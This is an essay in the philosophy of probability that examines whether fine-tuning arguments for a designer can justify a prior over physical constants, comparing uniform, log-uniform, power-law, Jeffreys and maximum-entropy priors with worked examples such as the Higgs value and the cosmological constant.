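The philosopher Hans Halvorson argued in 2014 that if the laws of physics supply probabilities, these probabilities undermine the argument for a designer. He imagined an urn containing 1 yellow ball and 99 purple balls, otherwise identical. Each ball is equally likely to be drawn, so we should give yellow a probability of 0.01, however the balls got into the urn. Similarly, Halvorson says, the laws of nature set the probability of a universe like ours. If that probability is tiny, it is tiny whether or not a designer is responsible for the laws, so a life-permitting universe is no evidence for a designer.

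Barnes replies that the contents of the urn don't tell us that every ball is equally likely to come out. That depends on how someone draws the ball, and Halvorson has added an assumption about it. Suppose we give a probability of 1/2 to a drawer who is indifferent to colour, 1/4 to one who wants yellow and 1/4 to one who wants purple. If the urn is transparent and the balls are easy to reach, a drawer with a preference will get the preferred colour. Then:

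P(yellow) = (1/2 × 0.01) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) ≈ 0.25

If the urn is deep and dark with a narrow neck, even a drawer who wants yellow will do no better than chance, and the probability of drawing yellow falls back to 0.01. With the transparent urn, drawing yellow raises the probability that the drawer wanted yellow from 25 percent to 98 percent.

The figure of 0.25 depends heavily on the prior over hypotheses. If we were 99 percent sure that the drawer was indifferent and divided the remaining 1 percent equally between the two preferences, the probability of yellow would be only about 1.5 percent. But Barnes needs only the general point that facts about the possible outcomes don't determine their probabilities. In his example, the laws a programmer chooses for a simulated universe may suggest a natural measure over starting conditions, but the programmer doesn't have to pick starting conditions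 at random according to that measure.

This is a good answer to Halvorson, but it is also a problem for some fine-tuning arguments. If the list of balls doesn't imply equal chances, then the list of values a constant might take doesn't imply a uniform prior. Barnes accepts this, but defends the uniform prior as an honest way to represent ignorance.

### Is ignorance the same as a low probability?

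Norton's objection, that people mistake having no evidence about the constants' values for a low probability, applies directly to this defence. *Cosmic Confusions* (Norton 2010) compares two imaginary theories about other universes. In one, a random process creates universes, and a known law spreads the probability of Planck's constant, h, thinly over a wide range. So h is unlikely to lie in any particular small interval, and we have evidence that it lies elsewhere. In the other, universes exist with different values of h, but we have no information about those values, so we have no evidence for or against h lying in that interval.

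According to Norton, probabilities can't represent this second situation because the probabilities of a statement and its negation have to add up to 1. If we express our ignorance by giving the small interval a probability of 0.001, we commit ourselves to 99.9 percent confidence that h lies outside it, even though we started with no information about h.

The mistake Norton calls the "inductive disjunctive fallacy" is to join many possibilities with "or", when the evidence is neutral about each of them, and conclude that the combination has strong support. One of his examples is van Inwagen's argument about why there is something rather than nothing. Van Inwagen argues that there is only one way for nothing to exist and infinitely many ways for something to exist, so if all of these are equally probable, the probability that nothing exists is 0. He suspected that something was wrong with the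 argument and asked to be told what it was. Norton answers that we have no evidence about any of these possibilities, and combining them doesn't create any.

Norton proposes a different rule for complete neutrality. Write [A] for the support that our background information gives to a statement A. If the information is completely neutral, a statement and its negation should have equal support, so [h ≤ 1] = [h > 1] and [h ≤ 2] = [h > 2]. A statement should also never have less support than another statement that implies it. Putting these together gives:

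[h ≤ 1] ≤ [h ≤ 2] = [h > 2] ≤ [h > 1] = [h ≤ 1]

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all four must be equal. Repeating the argument for other intervals shows that every interval has the same support, which Norton labels I. If he is right, the narrowness of the life-permitting range makes no difference, because a wide range would have the same support.

Norton's rule has awkward results in simpler cases. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,000 numbered boxes, and we have no idea how it got there. The rule gives "the prize is in box 1" the same support as "the prize is in one of the other 999 boxes". Most people would much rather bet on the other 999. Norton could answer that we know from experience with boxes and prizes that box 1 isn't usually special, but we have no comparable experience with universes. That seems a fair answer, but it leaves a disagreement about whether someone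 who knows nothing should think a value more likely to fall in a large range than in a small one.

Norton also acknowledges that he knows of no complete logic that covers both neutral evidence and evidence for or against a hypothesis. Neutral support therefore gives us no likelihood to put into Bayes' theorem, so we can't use it to compare chance with design or a multiverse. That comparison requires a probability, and assigning one to a constant with no known limit leads to a mathematical problem.

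### A uniform prior with no upper limit

The philosopher Alexander Pruss illustrates the problem with an imaginary constant, K. In suitable units its measured value is 12.4, and life is possible only if it lies between 8.0 and 20.2. The laws make sense for any positive value of K, and no law or process sets it. If we assume that K can't exceed some limit L, and use a uniform prior, the probability of the life-permitting range is its width divided by L:

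P(8.0 < K < 20.2) = 12.2 / L

As L increases, this probability shrinks towards zero, as it does for any other range of finite width. The table below compares Pruss's range with a much wider one, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰.

| Upper limit L | Probability of 8.0 to 20.2 | Probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 percent | almost 1 |
| 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | almost 1 |
| 10¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 percent |
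| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹⁹ | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| As L grows without limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

We can't avoid the shrinking by starting with an infinite range. Suppose a uniform prior covered all positive numbers. The intervals 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on all have the same length, so each must have the same probability, p. These probabilities have to add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if p is greater than zero, however small, and to zero if p is zero. No value of p works, so this prior can't exist. In technical terms, it is not normalizable.

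McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, concluded that the narrow life-permitting intervals "do not yield a probability at all". They also considered using the limit in the last row of the table anyway. Both ranges would then have a probability of zero, so a life-permitting range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ would be just as good a reason to reject chance as one from 8.0 to 20.2. Philosophers call the argument from the wide range the coarse-tuning argument. It would persuade hardly anyone, and if the fine-tuning argument works only when the coarse-tuning argument does, the fine-tuning argument looks bad too.

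Colyvan and colleagues made the same objection in 2005. They say that if every finite interval has a probability of zero, the class of life-permitting universes is not especially improbable. They add that we cannot apply Bayes' theorem with a zero probability, because the theorem divides by the probability of the evidence.

This last claim is mistaken because it confuses the probability of the evidence with its probability given chance. The probability of the evidence is an average over all the hypotheses, so it can be above zero even if chance gives the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose that design has a prior probability of 1/1,000 and gives a life-permitting universe a probability of 1/2. The probability of the evidence is then 1/2,000 even if chance contributes nothing, so Bayes' theorem applies. But the probability of design becomes exactly 1, and would do so for any nonzero prior,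 even 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as long as design gives the evidence a nonzero probability.

Another objection is that the argument of Colyvan and colleagues proves too much. If astronomers found the words "made by God" carved in English on the surface of every planet, similar reasoning would give this discovery a probability of zero, so it seems that even the carvings couldn't support a designer. Colyvan and colleagues reply that their argument rules out only one way of calculating the probabilities, in which every logically possible value counts equally. The carvings could still support a designer if another way of calculating gave them a low but nonzero probability.

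### Accepting the coarse-tuning argument

Some defenders of fine-tuning arguments accept that even a very wide life-permitting range would be evidence against chance, as long as it was finite. Koperski (2005), in *Should we care about fine-tuning?*, maintains that cosmologists are now supplying the measures that critics ask for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argues that assigning zero probability to every finite range is less objectionable than it seems.

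Pruss (2003) gives the most detailed defence in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*. Suppose you learn that a bomb will explode tomorrow somewhere in an infinite universe, and that no place is more likely than any other. You have no reason to worry, even though there is no uniform prior over infinite space. The bomb is more than 10⁴⁴ times as likely to explode somewhere in the Andromeda galaxy as within a thousand miles of the Earth, and there is infinitely more space beyond Andromeda. Adding more places where it might explode can only reduce the danger to you.

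Pruss applies the same reasoning to K. If we knew that K was less than 1,000, the probability of the life-permitting range would be 1.22 percent. Removing the limit allows more values outside the range and none inside it, so the probability should go down. This is true of any finite range, however wide. He concludes that the coarse-tuning argument is good.

Pruss tests this on a bet that most people would refuse. You stake $10,000 and lose it if K is less than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If K is greater, you get your stake back plus one dollar. Pruss thinks you should accept, since you win on all but a finite part of the range. He suggests people would refuse partly because they dislike risk and partly because a dollar is hardly worth the trouble.

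They might also refuse because they think K is probably less than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, since all the other constants are, in natural units. Pruss doubts this inference because the constants needn't have a common origin. But he points out that if the inference is good, it is reasonable to give a finite range a probability greater than zero. The prior then isn't uniform, and the mathematical problem disappears. So either the coarse-tuning argument is good, or there is an acceptable prior on which the fine-tuning argument might still work.

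This dilemma is a good answer to the charge that a fine-tuning argument can't even begin. But the width of the life-permitting range ought to matter, and on Pruss's account it doesn't. If we accept the coarse-tuning argument, it makes no difference whether the strong force can vary by 15 percent or by a factor of a thousand, since both ranges are finite, and physicists' work on these ranges becomes almost irrelevant. And because the likelihood on chance is zero, a suitable rival with even the smallest prior would be enough to refute chance completely. The philosopher Elliott Sober, a critic of fine-tuning arguments whom Fumagalli cites on this point, holds that the narrowness of the range affects how strongly the evidence counts against chance.

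### Changing the rules of probability

The proof that no uniform prior covers all positive numbers depends on a rule called countable additivity. Under this rule, if the events on an infinite numbered list exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Pruss suggests that we require only finite additivity, a weaker version of the rule that applies to finite lists.

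Pruss argues that we already accept cases where probabilities don't add up. If a number between 0 and 1 has a uniform prior, the probability that it equals 1/2, or any other exact value, is zero, yet the probability that it has some value is 1. Mathematicians allow this because there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 to put in a numbered list. He doubts that reasonable belief depends on this distinction between two sizes of infinity, which mathematicians drew only in the nineteenth century.

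With finite additivity, a prior can give probability 0 to every finite interval and 1 to the positive numbers as a whole, and a set's probability can stay the same when we shift the set up the line. The prior can also give unbounded sets probabilities between 0 and 1. If life were possible only in the first tenth of every unit interval (0 to 0.1, 1 to 1.1, 2 to 2.1 and so on), the life-permitting set would have a probability of 0.1. Bayes' theorem still holds. Timothy McGrew objected that statisticians need countable additivity for results such as the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many small random errors follow a bell curve. Pruss replies that a related theorem, which limits how far the sum of a given number of errors can depart from the curve, needs only finite additivity.

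Pruss gives a reason for keeping finite additivity. Suppose you give probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 to two events that can't both happen, but 2/3 instead of 5/6 to the event that one of them happens. Someone can then offer you a set of bets that each look acceptable to you but together lose you money whatever happens. Pruss asks what comparable reason there is for countable additivity.

A uniform prior over all positive numbers can lead you to a guaranteed loss if you can bet both before and after learning something. Suppose that K and another constant, M, are independent and each have such a prior. You have no reason to expect either to be larger, so a ticket that pays $1 if K is larger than M seems worth 50 cents, and you buy one. Then a physicist measures K and finds 12.4. The probability that M is less than 12.4 is zero, so the ticket is now worthless to you, and you would sell it for a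 penny. The same would have happened if the physicist had found 10¹⁰⁰ or any other number, so you could have predicted the 49-cent loss before you bought the ticket.

A defender could reply that you should foresee the loss and refuse to buy the ticket. Even so, you can be sure in advance that measuring K will convince you that M is larger, and that measuring M instead would convince you that K is larger. This oddity doesn't show that the weaker rule is inconsistent, but it makes such a prior a poor guide to what we should expect of physical constants.

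The alternative is to use infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Mathematicians have consistent theories of them. If each interval of length 1 has an infinitesimal probability i, the range from 8.0 to 20.2 has a probability of 12.2i, and the range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ has a probability of about 10¹⁰i. The wide range is then about 800 million times as probable as the narrow one, so fine-tuning is stronger evidence than coarse-tuning.

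McGrew found a contradiction in the simplest version of this idea. Dividing the positive numbers into intervals of length 1 gives a total probability of i + i + i + …, and dividing them into intervals of length 2 gives 2i + 2i + 2i + …. Under countable additivity, the second sum should be twice the first, because each of its terms is twice as large. But both sums are the same probability, so it would have to be zero, and it also has to be at least i. Pruss concluded in 2003 that infinitesimals don't help. He also considered letting K range up to some infinitely large number, but found that any choice of that number would be arbitrary. This approach would also give probability to infinitely large values of K, although physics uses only ordinary numbers.

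Fumagalli is more favourable, citing the work of Vieri Benci and co-authors. Their theory replaces countable additivity with a rule for infinite sums that keeps track of how many terms there are. Intervals of length 2 are each twice as probable as intervals of length 1, but there are half as many of them, so the two totals agree. The theory avoids McGrew's contradiction, but its probabilities aren't uniform in every sense. Every possible value has a probability greater than zero, so the set of values above 1 must be less probable than the set of all positive values, although it is the same set shifted up by 1. The size of the infinitesimal probabilities also depends on choices that physics doesn't determine.

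Infinitesimals also don't remove the main objection to coarse-tuning arguments. Both 12.2i and 10¹⁰i are smaller than every positive ordinary number, so either range would be overwhelming evidence for any rival to chance that has an ordinary prior and an ordinary likelihood. The difference between the two ranges would matter only if the rival's prior were infinitesimal too.

### Limiting the range

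The table shows that if K has a largest possible value, fine-tuning and coarse-tuning again differ in probability. With a limit of a million, the range from 8.0 to 20.2 has a probability of about one in 80,000, while the range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ has a probability of almost one, but such a limit is hard to justify.

The fine-tuning argument needs a finite range of possible values that is wide enough to make the life-permitting part look small. Colyvan and colleagues argue that no ordinary sense of "possible" supplies one. Every value is logically possible and seems conceivable, but only one is consistent with the actual laws and constants. They remark that the choice of range itself "needs to be fine tuned".

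John Leslie argued that we can consider only a local area. If a bullet hits a fly on a wall and there are no other flies nearby, we may suspect that a marksman fired it, even if other parts of the wall are covered with flies. Colyvan and colleagues ask how large the local area should be. For the bullet, it is the area where an unaimed shot might have landed, which we can estimate from what we know about guns, but we have no comparable knowledge of how constants get their values.

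Barnes replies that a constant has no existence apart from its theory. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, defines the gravitational constant. If a theory stops making sense when a parameter exceeds a certain value, larger values of that parameter aren't possible. For masses and energy densities, physicists place this limit at the Planck scale. Barnes also argues that the problem isn't specific to fine-tuning for life, so physicists have to solve it anyway. To calculate the probability of any data under a theory with free parameters, we need a prior over those parameters. If the prior isn't normalizable, we can't calculate that probability, and the theory is untestable.

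That is true of the probability of a whole theory, but much of physics doesn't depend on such probabilities. As Barnes notes, scientists can often use a prior that isn't normalizable when they estimate the value of a parameter. They assume that the prior is flat near the measured value, and its unknown height cancels because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction in Bayes' theorem. The height doesn't cancel when they calculate how probable the data were on the theory as a whole, as a fine-tuning argument requires. Critics can therefore reject the use of such a prior in fine-tuning arguments without rejecting ordinary measurement.

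One of Barnes's examples shows how easily a limit on a constant can assume the evidence. In Henry Cavendish's experiment to measure gravity, two small masses hang at the ends of a rod, and two larger masses attract them. If the gravitational constant were enormous, the small masses would crush the rod, so the apparatus's stability puts an upper limit on the constant. Barnes admits that this is "almost cheating", because the existence of the apparatus is itself data. If we limited the constants by requiring that solid objects could exist, we would already have assumed much of what life requires.

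A limit that comes from the theory alone avoids this fault. But the point at which our theories fail may limit only what we can calculate, not what could exist. If a deeper theory applies beyond that point, there might be possible universes there, and some might contain life. Barnes can reply that he is testing only our present theories. He can then claim that life is surprising according to those theories, which is a weaker claim than that a life-permitting universe was improbable.

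Colyvan and colleagues think the argument would be stronger if the laws of physics supplied both a range and a probability distribution over it, but they still see difficulties. A designer could have chosen different laws, with a different range. And if a law made life-permitting values extremely improbable, we would have reason to doubt that distribution and to prefer one that put most of its probability on those values. They say fine-tuning is at least as good an argument for such a distribution as for a designer.

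The second difficulty is less serious than it looks. A distribution that fits the life-permitting range is a tailored hypothesis unless there is some independent reason to expect its shape. It is like supposing that a die was loaded to give one particular run of throws. The hypothesis of a designer who wants life may also need independent support, so neither hypothesis is favored by default.

### Giving up the uniform prior

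Most of these difficulties arise because the prior is uniform over an infinite range. Hawthorne and Isaacs (2017), who defend the argument for a designer, deny that it depends on treating all values, or all regions of equal size, as equally probable. They argue that it needs only a low probability that the constant would fall in the life-permitting range if its value were due to chance. A prior over all positive numbers can be normalizable if it gives less and less probability to larger values.

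Assigning probabilities that add up to 1 removes the coarse-tuning objection without changing the rules of probability. Even if every positive value is possible, 99 percent of the total probability must lie within some finite range. A life-permitting range that covers only a little of this finite range may be good evidence against chance, but one that covers all of it is not.

*Sometimes Size Does Not Matter* (2022) defends a method of this kind, which Daniel Díaz-Pachón, Ola Hössjer and Robert Marks proposed in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* The method uses maximum-entropy priors, which spread the probability as widely as possible while respecting whatever we already assume about the parameter. If all we assume is that K is positive and has a certain average value, m, over the possibilities, the maximum-entropy prior is an exponential curve. The probability that K exceeds x is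 e^(−x/m), so for Pruss's constant:

P(8.0 < K < 20.2) = e^(−8.0/m) − e^(−20.2/m)

For the same life-permitting range, the probability of life is about 0.0012 percent if m is a million, 33 percent if m is 12.4, the same as the measured value, and 0.03 percent if m is 1. If m is 1 and life requires K to be greater than 100, the life-permitting range is infinitely wide, but the probability of life is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A narrow range is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low probability.

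The calculation gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen m. We can't take m from the measured value, because the prior is meant to describe what we should have expected before the measurement. For Pruss's life-permitting range to have a probability below one in a thousand, m has to be less than about 1.2 or more than about 12,000. Someone who chooses a value of m between these limits will not find the range very improbable, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one choice of m to another.

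Norton gives an example of how arbitrary prior probabilities can mislead us. Suppose that a cosmic parameter can take any of an infinite list of values, and we know nothing about which is correct. The probabilities have to get smaller along the list to add up to 1, and we choose them arbitrarily. We give the 135th value a probability of 0.00095 and the 136th a probability of 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every value except these two. By Bayes' theorem, we should now be 95 percent sure of the 135th value. The evidence didn't favour either one, so our confidence comes entirely from our arbitrary choice.

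Subjective Bayesians, who allow people to start with different priors, often say that enough evidence will bring people's opinions together. Norton's example shows that this can fail when the evidence doesn't favor any of the remaining values over the others. The problem is worse for fine-tuning, because we have no other universes to observe that could correct a bad prior.

Hawthorne and Isaacs can reply that an argument doesn't need one correct prior, as long as every reasonable prior makes the life-permitting range improbable on chance. The priors can differ by many powers of ten about how improbable it is. This position is coherent and requires much less than a uniform prior over an infinite line. But it needs a reason to exclude priors that put a large share of their probability inside the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible reasons. First, the actual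 values of the constants show no simple pattern, so someone who expected elegant laws would not have predicted them. Second, for the Higgs value and the cosmological constant, the expectations particle physicists call naturalness favor values very far from the actual ones. Neither reason selects a particular distribution, and both depend on judgements about physics that the narrowness of the life-permitting range doesn't support.

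## How much does the answer depend on the prior over a finite range?

If a constant has a largest possible value, we can put a uniform prior over its possible values, but the answer still depends on how we write the constant. Physicists can write the same constant as x, x² or the logarithm of x, and a prior that is uniform in one of these isn't uniform in the others.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example in 1989. A factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want to know the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less. Under the principle of indifference, we give equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. If we apply the principle to side length, the answer is 1/2. If we apply it to the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square centimetres, the answer is 1/4, because a cube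 with a 1-centimetre side has a face of 1 square centimetre. If we apply it to volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, the answer is 1/8. The answer depends on which quantity we choose, even though our information about the factory is the same in each case.

The answers differ because squaring a number moves small values closer together. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 10 percent chance that x² is less than 0.01, because this happens whenever x is less than 0.1, yet the interval from 0 to 0.01 covers only 1 percent of the possible values of x². With the cubes, this effect changes the answer by a factor of four at most. It is much larger when the range of interest is a tiny part of the whole, as it is for some physical constants.

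### One range, many probabilities

Barnes (2020), in *A Reasonable Little Question*, gives life-permitting limits for the square of the Higgs value, v². In Planck units, v² has to lie between a = 6 × 10⁻³⁵ and b = 10⁻³³. The measured value is about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, and the upper limit of the possible values is 1. If the prior is uniform in v², the probability of the life-permitting range is:

P = b − a ≈ 10⁻³³

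If the prior is uniform in v, we have to take the square roots of the limits:

P = √b − √a = 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ − 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷

A log-uniform prior gives the same probability to each factor of ten. It needs a lower limit above zero, because there are infinitely many factors of ten between 1 and 0. If we choose 10⁻⁶⁰, the possible values of v² cover 60 factors of ten. The life-permitting range covers log₁₀(b/a), or about 1.22 of them:

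P = 1.22 / 60 ≈ 0.02

The probability is now 2 percent, more than 10³¹ times the result for v². All three calculations use the same physics and the same limits for life.

Other priors give results in between. If the prior is uniform in (v²)ᵏ, the probability is bᵏ − aᵏ. Statisticians call this a power-law prior because its density in v² is proportional to (v²)ᵏ⁻¹.

| Prior uniform in | k | Probability of the life-permitting range |
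|---|---|---|
| v⁴ | 2 | 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| v² | 1 | 10⁻³³ |
| v | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| √v | 0.25 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| v to the power 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 8,000 |
| v to the power 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 percent |
| log v, with v² above 10⁻⁶⁰ | – | 2 percent |

Barnes remarks in a footnote that power-law priors make little difference to cases of fine-tuning unless they are very close to log-uniform. The table supports him that the probability is small, since k has to be below about 0.07 before the probability exceeds one in a thousand. But its size varies by dozens of powers of ten depending on the prior.

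Even a log-uniform prior depends on the choice of variable. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, uses a simplified model of the Z boson, a particle whose mass is proportional to the Higgs value. In the model, the square of the mass is a difference between two numbers:

M² = Λ² − μ²

Here Λ is a fixed energy of 10¹⁸ GeV and μ is an unknown parameter. The measured mass M is about 100 GeV, so μ has to match Λ to about one part in 10³². Putting the log-uniform prior on M makes a mass near 100 GeV as probable as one near any other power of ten, but putting it on μ makes that mass less probable by a factor of about 10³².

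The same happens with the Higgs limits. Suppose v² = 1 − u in Planck units, and u has a log-uniform prior between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 1. The probability of the life-permitting range is then about 7 × 10⁻³⁶, rather than 2 percent. So a "log-uniform prior" doesn't determine a probability until we specify which quantity has the log-uniform distribution. Physicists disagree about whether the Higgs value is a difference of this kind.

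A change of variable can also make apparent tuning disappear. The energy at which the strong nuclear force becomes strong depends exponentially on a number that sets the force's strength at higher energies, so a small change in that number makes a huge difference to the energy. This looks like fine-tuning, but *Naturalness and Fisher Information* (2026) shows that the tuning vanishes if we replace the number with a constant multiple of its reciprocal.

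### Moving the limits

How much each end of the range matters depends on the prior. According to *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025), it is unclear whether the Planck scale is the right upper limit. If some undiscovered physics kept the Higgs value v below 1,000 GeV, about four times its measured value, the probability of the life-permitting range would be about 14 percent with a prior uniform in v² and 29 percent with a prior uniform in v. Raising the limit to the Planck scale reduces the v² result by a factor of about 10³², but reduces the log-uniform result only from about 4 percent to 2 percent.

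With a log-uniform prior, the probability depends on the lower limit instead, but not very strongly. It is 3.5 percent if the lowest possible value of v² is 10⁻³⁵, and 1 percent if that value is 10⁻¹²⁰. For the probability to be as small as 10⁻³³, the prior would have to span about 10³³ factors of ten.

The cosmological constant behaves differently because life is possible however close to zero it is. Barnes uses a generous life-permitting range of 10⁻⁹⁰ of the Planck density on either side of zero. With a uniform prior between plus and minus the Planck density, the probability of a life-permitting value is 10⁻⁹⁰. If the constant's absolute value instead has a log-uniform prior between 10⁻¹⁸⁰ and 1, half of the factors of ten lie below 10⁻⁹⁰, so the probability is 50 percent. As the lower cutoff decreases further, this probability approaches 1, whereas for the Higgs value it approaches zero.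 A log-uniform prior thus removes the apparent improbability of a constant that could be zero, but only reduces it for a constant that must be small without being too small.

### What could single out one prior?

We can't use the principle of indifference to choose between these priors because each is uniform over a different variable. A continuous quantity, unlike a die, has no single natural set of cases to treat as equally likely.

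One way to choose a prior is to look for features of the problem that shouldn't affect the answer. A puzzle published in 1889 by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows how this can work. Bertrand asked how probable it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the two ends of the chord at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

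The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that because the puzzle doesn't specify exactly where the circle is, moving it slightly shouldn't change the answer. Only the answer 1/2 passes this test. Jaynes also threw broom straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and the results agreed with him. But someone who picked the chords in another way would get different results, so his answer depends on how thrown straws land. We can't check a prior over constants in a comparable way.

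#### Jeffreys' rules

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys applied similar reasoning to quantities such as lengths and masses. If we have no idea of the scale of a positive quantity x, multiplying every value by the same number shouldn't change our probabilities. This requires a density proportional to 1/x, which is the log-uniform prior:

P(a < x < b) = ln(b/a) / ln(largest value / smallest value)

Multiplying every value by ten leaves the ratios unchanged, and so does switching between x, x² and x³. This solves part of the cube puzzle. If the factory's smallest cube has a side of 0.02 centimetres, the probability of a side of 1 centimetre or less is 85 percent, whether we calculate it from lengths, areas or volumes. But the puzzle doesn't mention a smallest cube, and if the smallest side is 0.2 centimetres, the probability is 70 percent. Without limits on the range, the probabilities add up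 to infinity. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) describes Jeffreys' prior as the most widely accepted solution for scale parameters, but notes that many people distrust it because it breaks the axioms of probability.

The argument is also weaker for a constant with an upper limit. Multiplying v² by ten would push some of its possible values beyond the Planck scale, so the problem is no longer the same at every scale. And v² in Planck units is a pure number, so changing from metres to feet doesn't change it. Jeffreys' prior may still be a sensible way to express ignorance about how large v² is, but the symmetry no longer requires it.

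Jeffreys later proposed a more general rule, which uses a quantity called Fisher information. For a parameter θ, this is:

I(θ) = the average of [d ln P(data | θ) / dθ]²

The Fisher information I(θ) measures how sharply the probabilities of different experimental results change when θ changes slightly. Jeffreys' rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(θ). If we rewrite the theory using another variable, the Fisher information changes in a way that keeps the probability of any range the same, so the answer doesn't depend on which variable we use.

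But the prior this rule gives depends on the experiment. If our instrument measures v with the same absolute error at every value, the prior is uniform in v. If it measures v² with a constant absolute error, the prior is uniform in v². If its error is a constant percentage, the prior is log-uniform. These are the three priors we started with, and the design of an instrument seems to have no bearing on what value the Higgs field was likely to have. The rule gives no prior at all if we take the existence of life as the data. In the simple model, life is certain inside the range and impossible outside it, so the Fisher information is zero everywhere except at the edges, where it isn't defined.

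#### Maximum entropy

The maximum-entropy method needs a formula for how widely a prior spreads its probability. For a continuous quantity, the entropy of a prior with density p(x) is:

H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

If we know only that x lies between two limits, the uniform prior has the highest entropy. But if we calculate the entropy in terms of x² instead, the prior with the highest entropy is uniform in x², and so not uniform in x. We can remove this dependence on the choice of variable by replacing ln p(x) in the entropy formula with ln[p(x)/m(x)], where m(x) is a reference density that changes along with the variable. If we still know only the limits, the prior with the highest entropy is then m(x) itself, so choosing the reference density amounts to choosing the prior.

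### The largest probability in a family

The exponential prior that maximum entropy gives for a positive constant depends on the prior's average, which nobody knows. In *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks therefore calculate the probability of the life-permitting range for every possible average and keep the largest. If even that probability is small, they conclude that the constant is finely tuned. They assume that the constant has no upper limit and that we can treat its actual value as a draw from one of the priors.

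Suppose that the life-permitting range runs from x(1 − ε) to x(1 + ε). The largest probability that any exponential prior can give this range is about 0.74ε when ε is small. In one of their examples, the ratio of the gravitational constant to the square of the Hubble constant (the universe's expansion rate), ε is 10⁻⁶⁰, so no exponential prior can give the range a probability above about 7 × 10⁻⁶¹. This example describes how close the early universe was to the critical density, and inflation might explain that closeness.

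*Sometimes Size Does Not Matter*, by the same authors, shows that other families of priors give different results. Some of these families need a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, S, which is the prior's squared average divided by its variance. When S is large, the prior is concentrated around its average.

| Possible values | Family of priors | Largest probability of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Exponential, any average | 0.74ε |
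| Positive | Gamma or Weibull (bell-like curves of varying width), S limited | 0.8ε√S |
| Positive | Gamma or Weibull, S unlimited | 1 |
| Positive or negative | Normal, centred on zero, range excludes zero | 0.48ε |
| Positive or negative | Normal, centred on zero, range includes zero | 1 |
| Positive or negative | Normal, any centre and any width | 1 |

The limit on S matters because the largest probability is 1 whenever the family contains priors that concentrate all their probability inside the range. With ε = 10⁻⁶⁰, the constant counts as finely tuned as long as √S is much smaller than 10⁶⁰, a very weak condition. With ε = 0.1, a limit of S = 100 already makes the method uninformative.

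A large maximum probability doesn't show that a constant is not finely tuned, because the true prior might be one in the family that gives a lower probability. The 2021 paper treated the amplitude of the density variations in the early universe as coarsely tuned because a life-permitting range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ gave a maximum probability of about 0.70. The 2022 paper more cautiously calls such results inconclusive.

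The method is also inconclusive for the Higgs value. The formula behind the 0.70 result gives about 0.79 for the limits on v², and 0.48 with an exponential prior over v instead. The most favourable prior over v² has an average of about 3.3 × 10⁻³⁴, which is close to the measured value. The central question is whether it is reasonable to include such a prior. Someone who expects values near the Planck scale would exclude it, which would make the probability tiny. Because the method includes every average, it compares the width of the life-permitting range with the values inside it, not with the Planck scale. It therefore detects what Adams calls sensitive tuning, but not the hierarchical tuning that makes the Higgs value look remarkable.

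The cosmological constant shows how much the answer depends on the choice of variable. Its life-permitting range includes zero, so a family of normal priors centred on zero gives that range a largest probability of 1. But physicists often describe the constant as the sum of two contributions that nearly cancel, and the authors suggest applying their method to the ratio of these contributions. For life to be possible, this ratio has to be within about one part in 10¹²⁰ of −1, so a family of the same kind would give a largest probability of around 10⁻¹²⁰.

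The 2022 paper proposes solving this dependence on the variable by adding a constraint for each variable we want to consider, so that the family includes the maximum-entropy priors for all of them. This makes the result fairer, but enlarging the family can only raise the largest probability or leave it unchanged, and someone still has to decide which variables to consider. A later paper, *Is It Possible to Know Cosmological Fine-tuning?*, concludes that most claimed examples of fine-tuning can't be formally assessed as such. The exception is a parameter that can't be negative and has a life-permitting range that is small relative to its observed value. The life-permitting range of the Higgs value is too wide to meet that condition.

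### Can we rule out some priors?

If there were good reasons to reject the log-uniform prior, the Higgs value would still look extremely improbable on chance. Barnes rejects it because a Higgs value of zero is possible. A log-uniform prior that extends down to zero isn't normalizable, and any lower cutoff adds a number that the theory doesn't contain. A uniform prior needs only two limits, zero and the Planck scale, which Barnes takes from the theory.

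This is a good reason not to use a log-uniform prior over every positive value, but it doesn't rule out nearly log-uniform priors. A prior that is uniform in (v²)ᵏ is normalizable for any k above zero, without a lower cutoff. With k = 0.013, it gives the life-permitting range a probability of 1.3 percent, the highest that any prior of this type can give. Barnes could reply that 0.013 is as arbitrary as a cutoff, but k = 1 also needs a justification, and he bases his on the physics of the Higgs field, not on a mathematical rule for representing ignorance.

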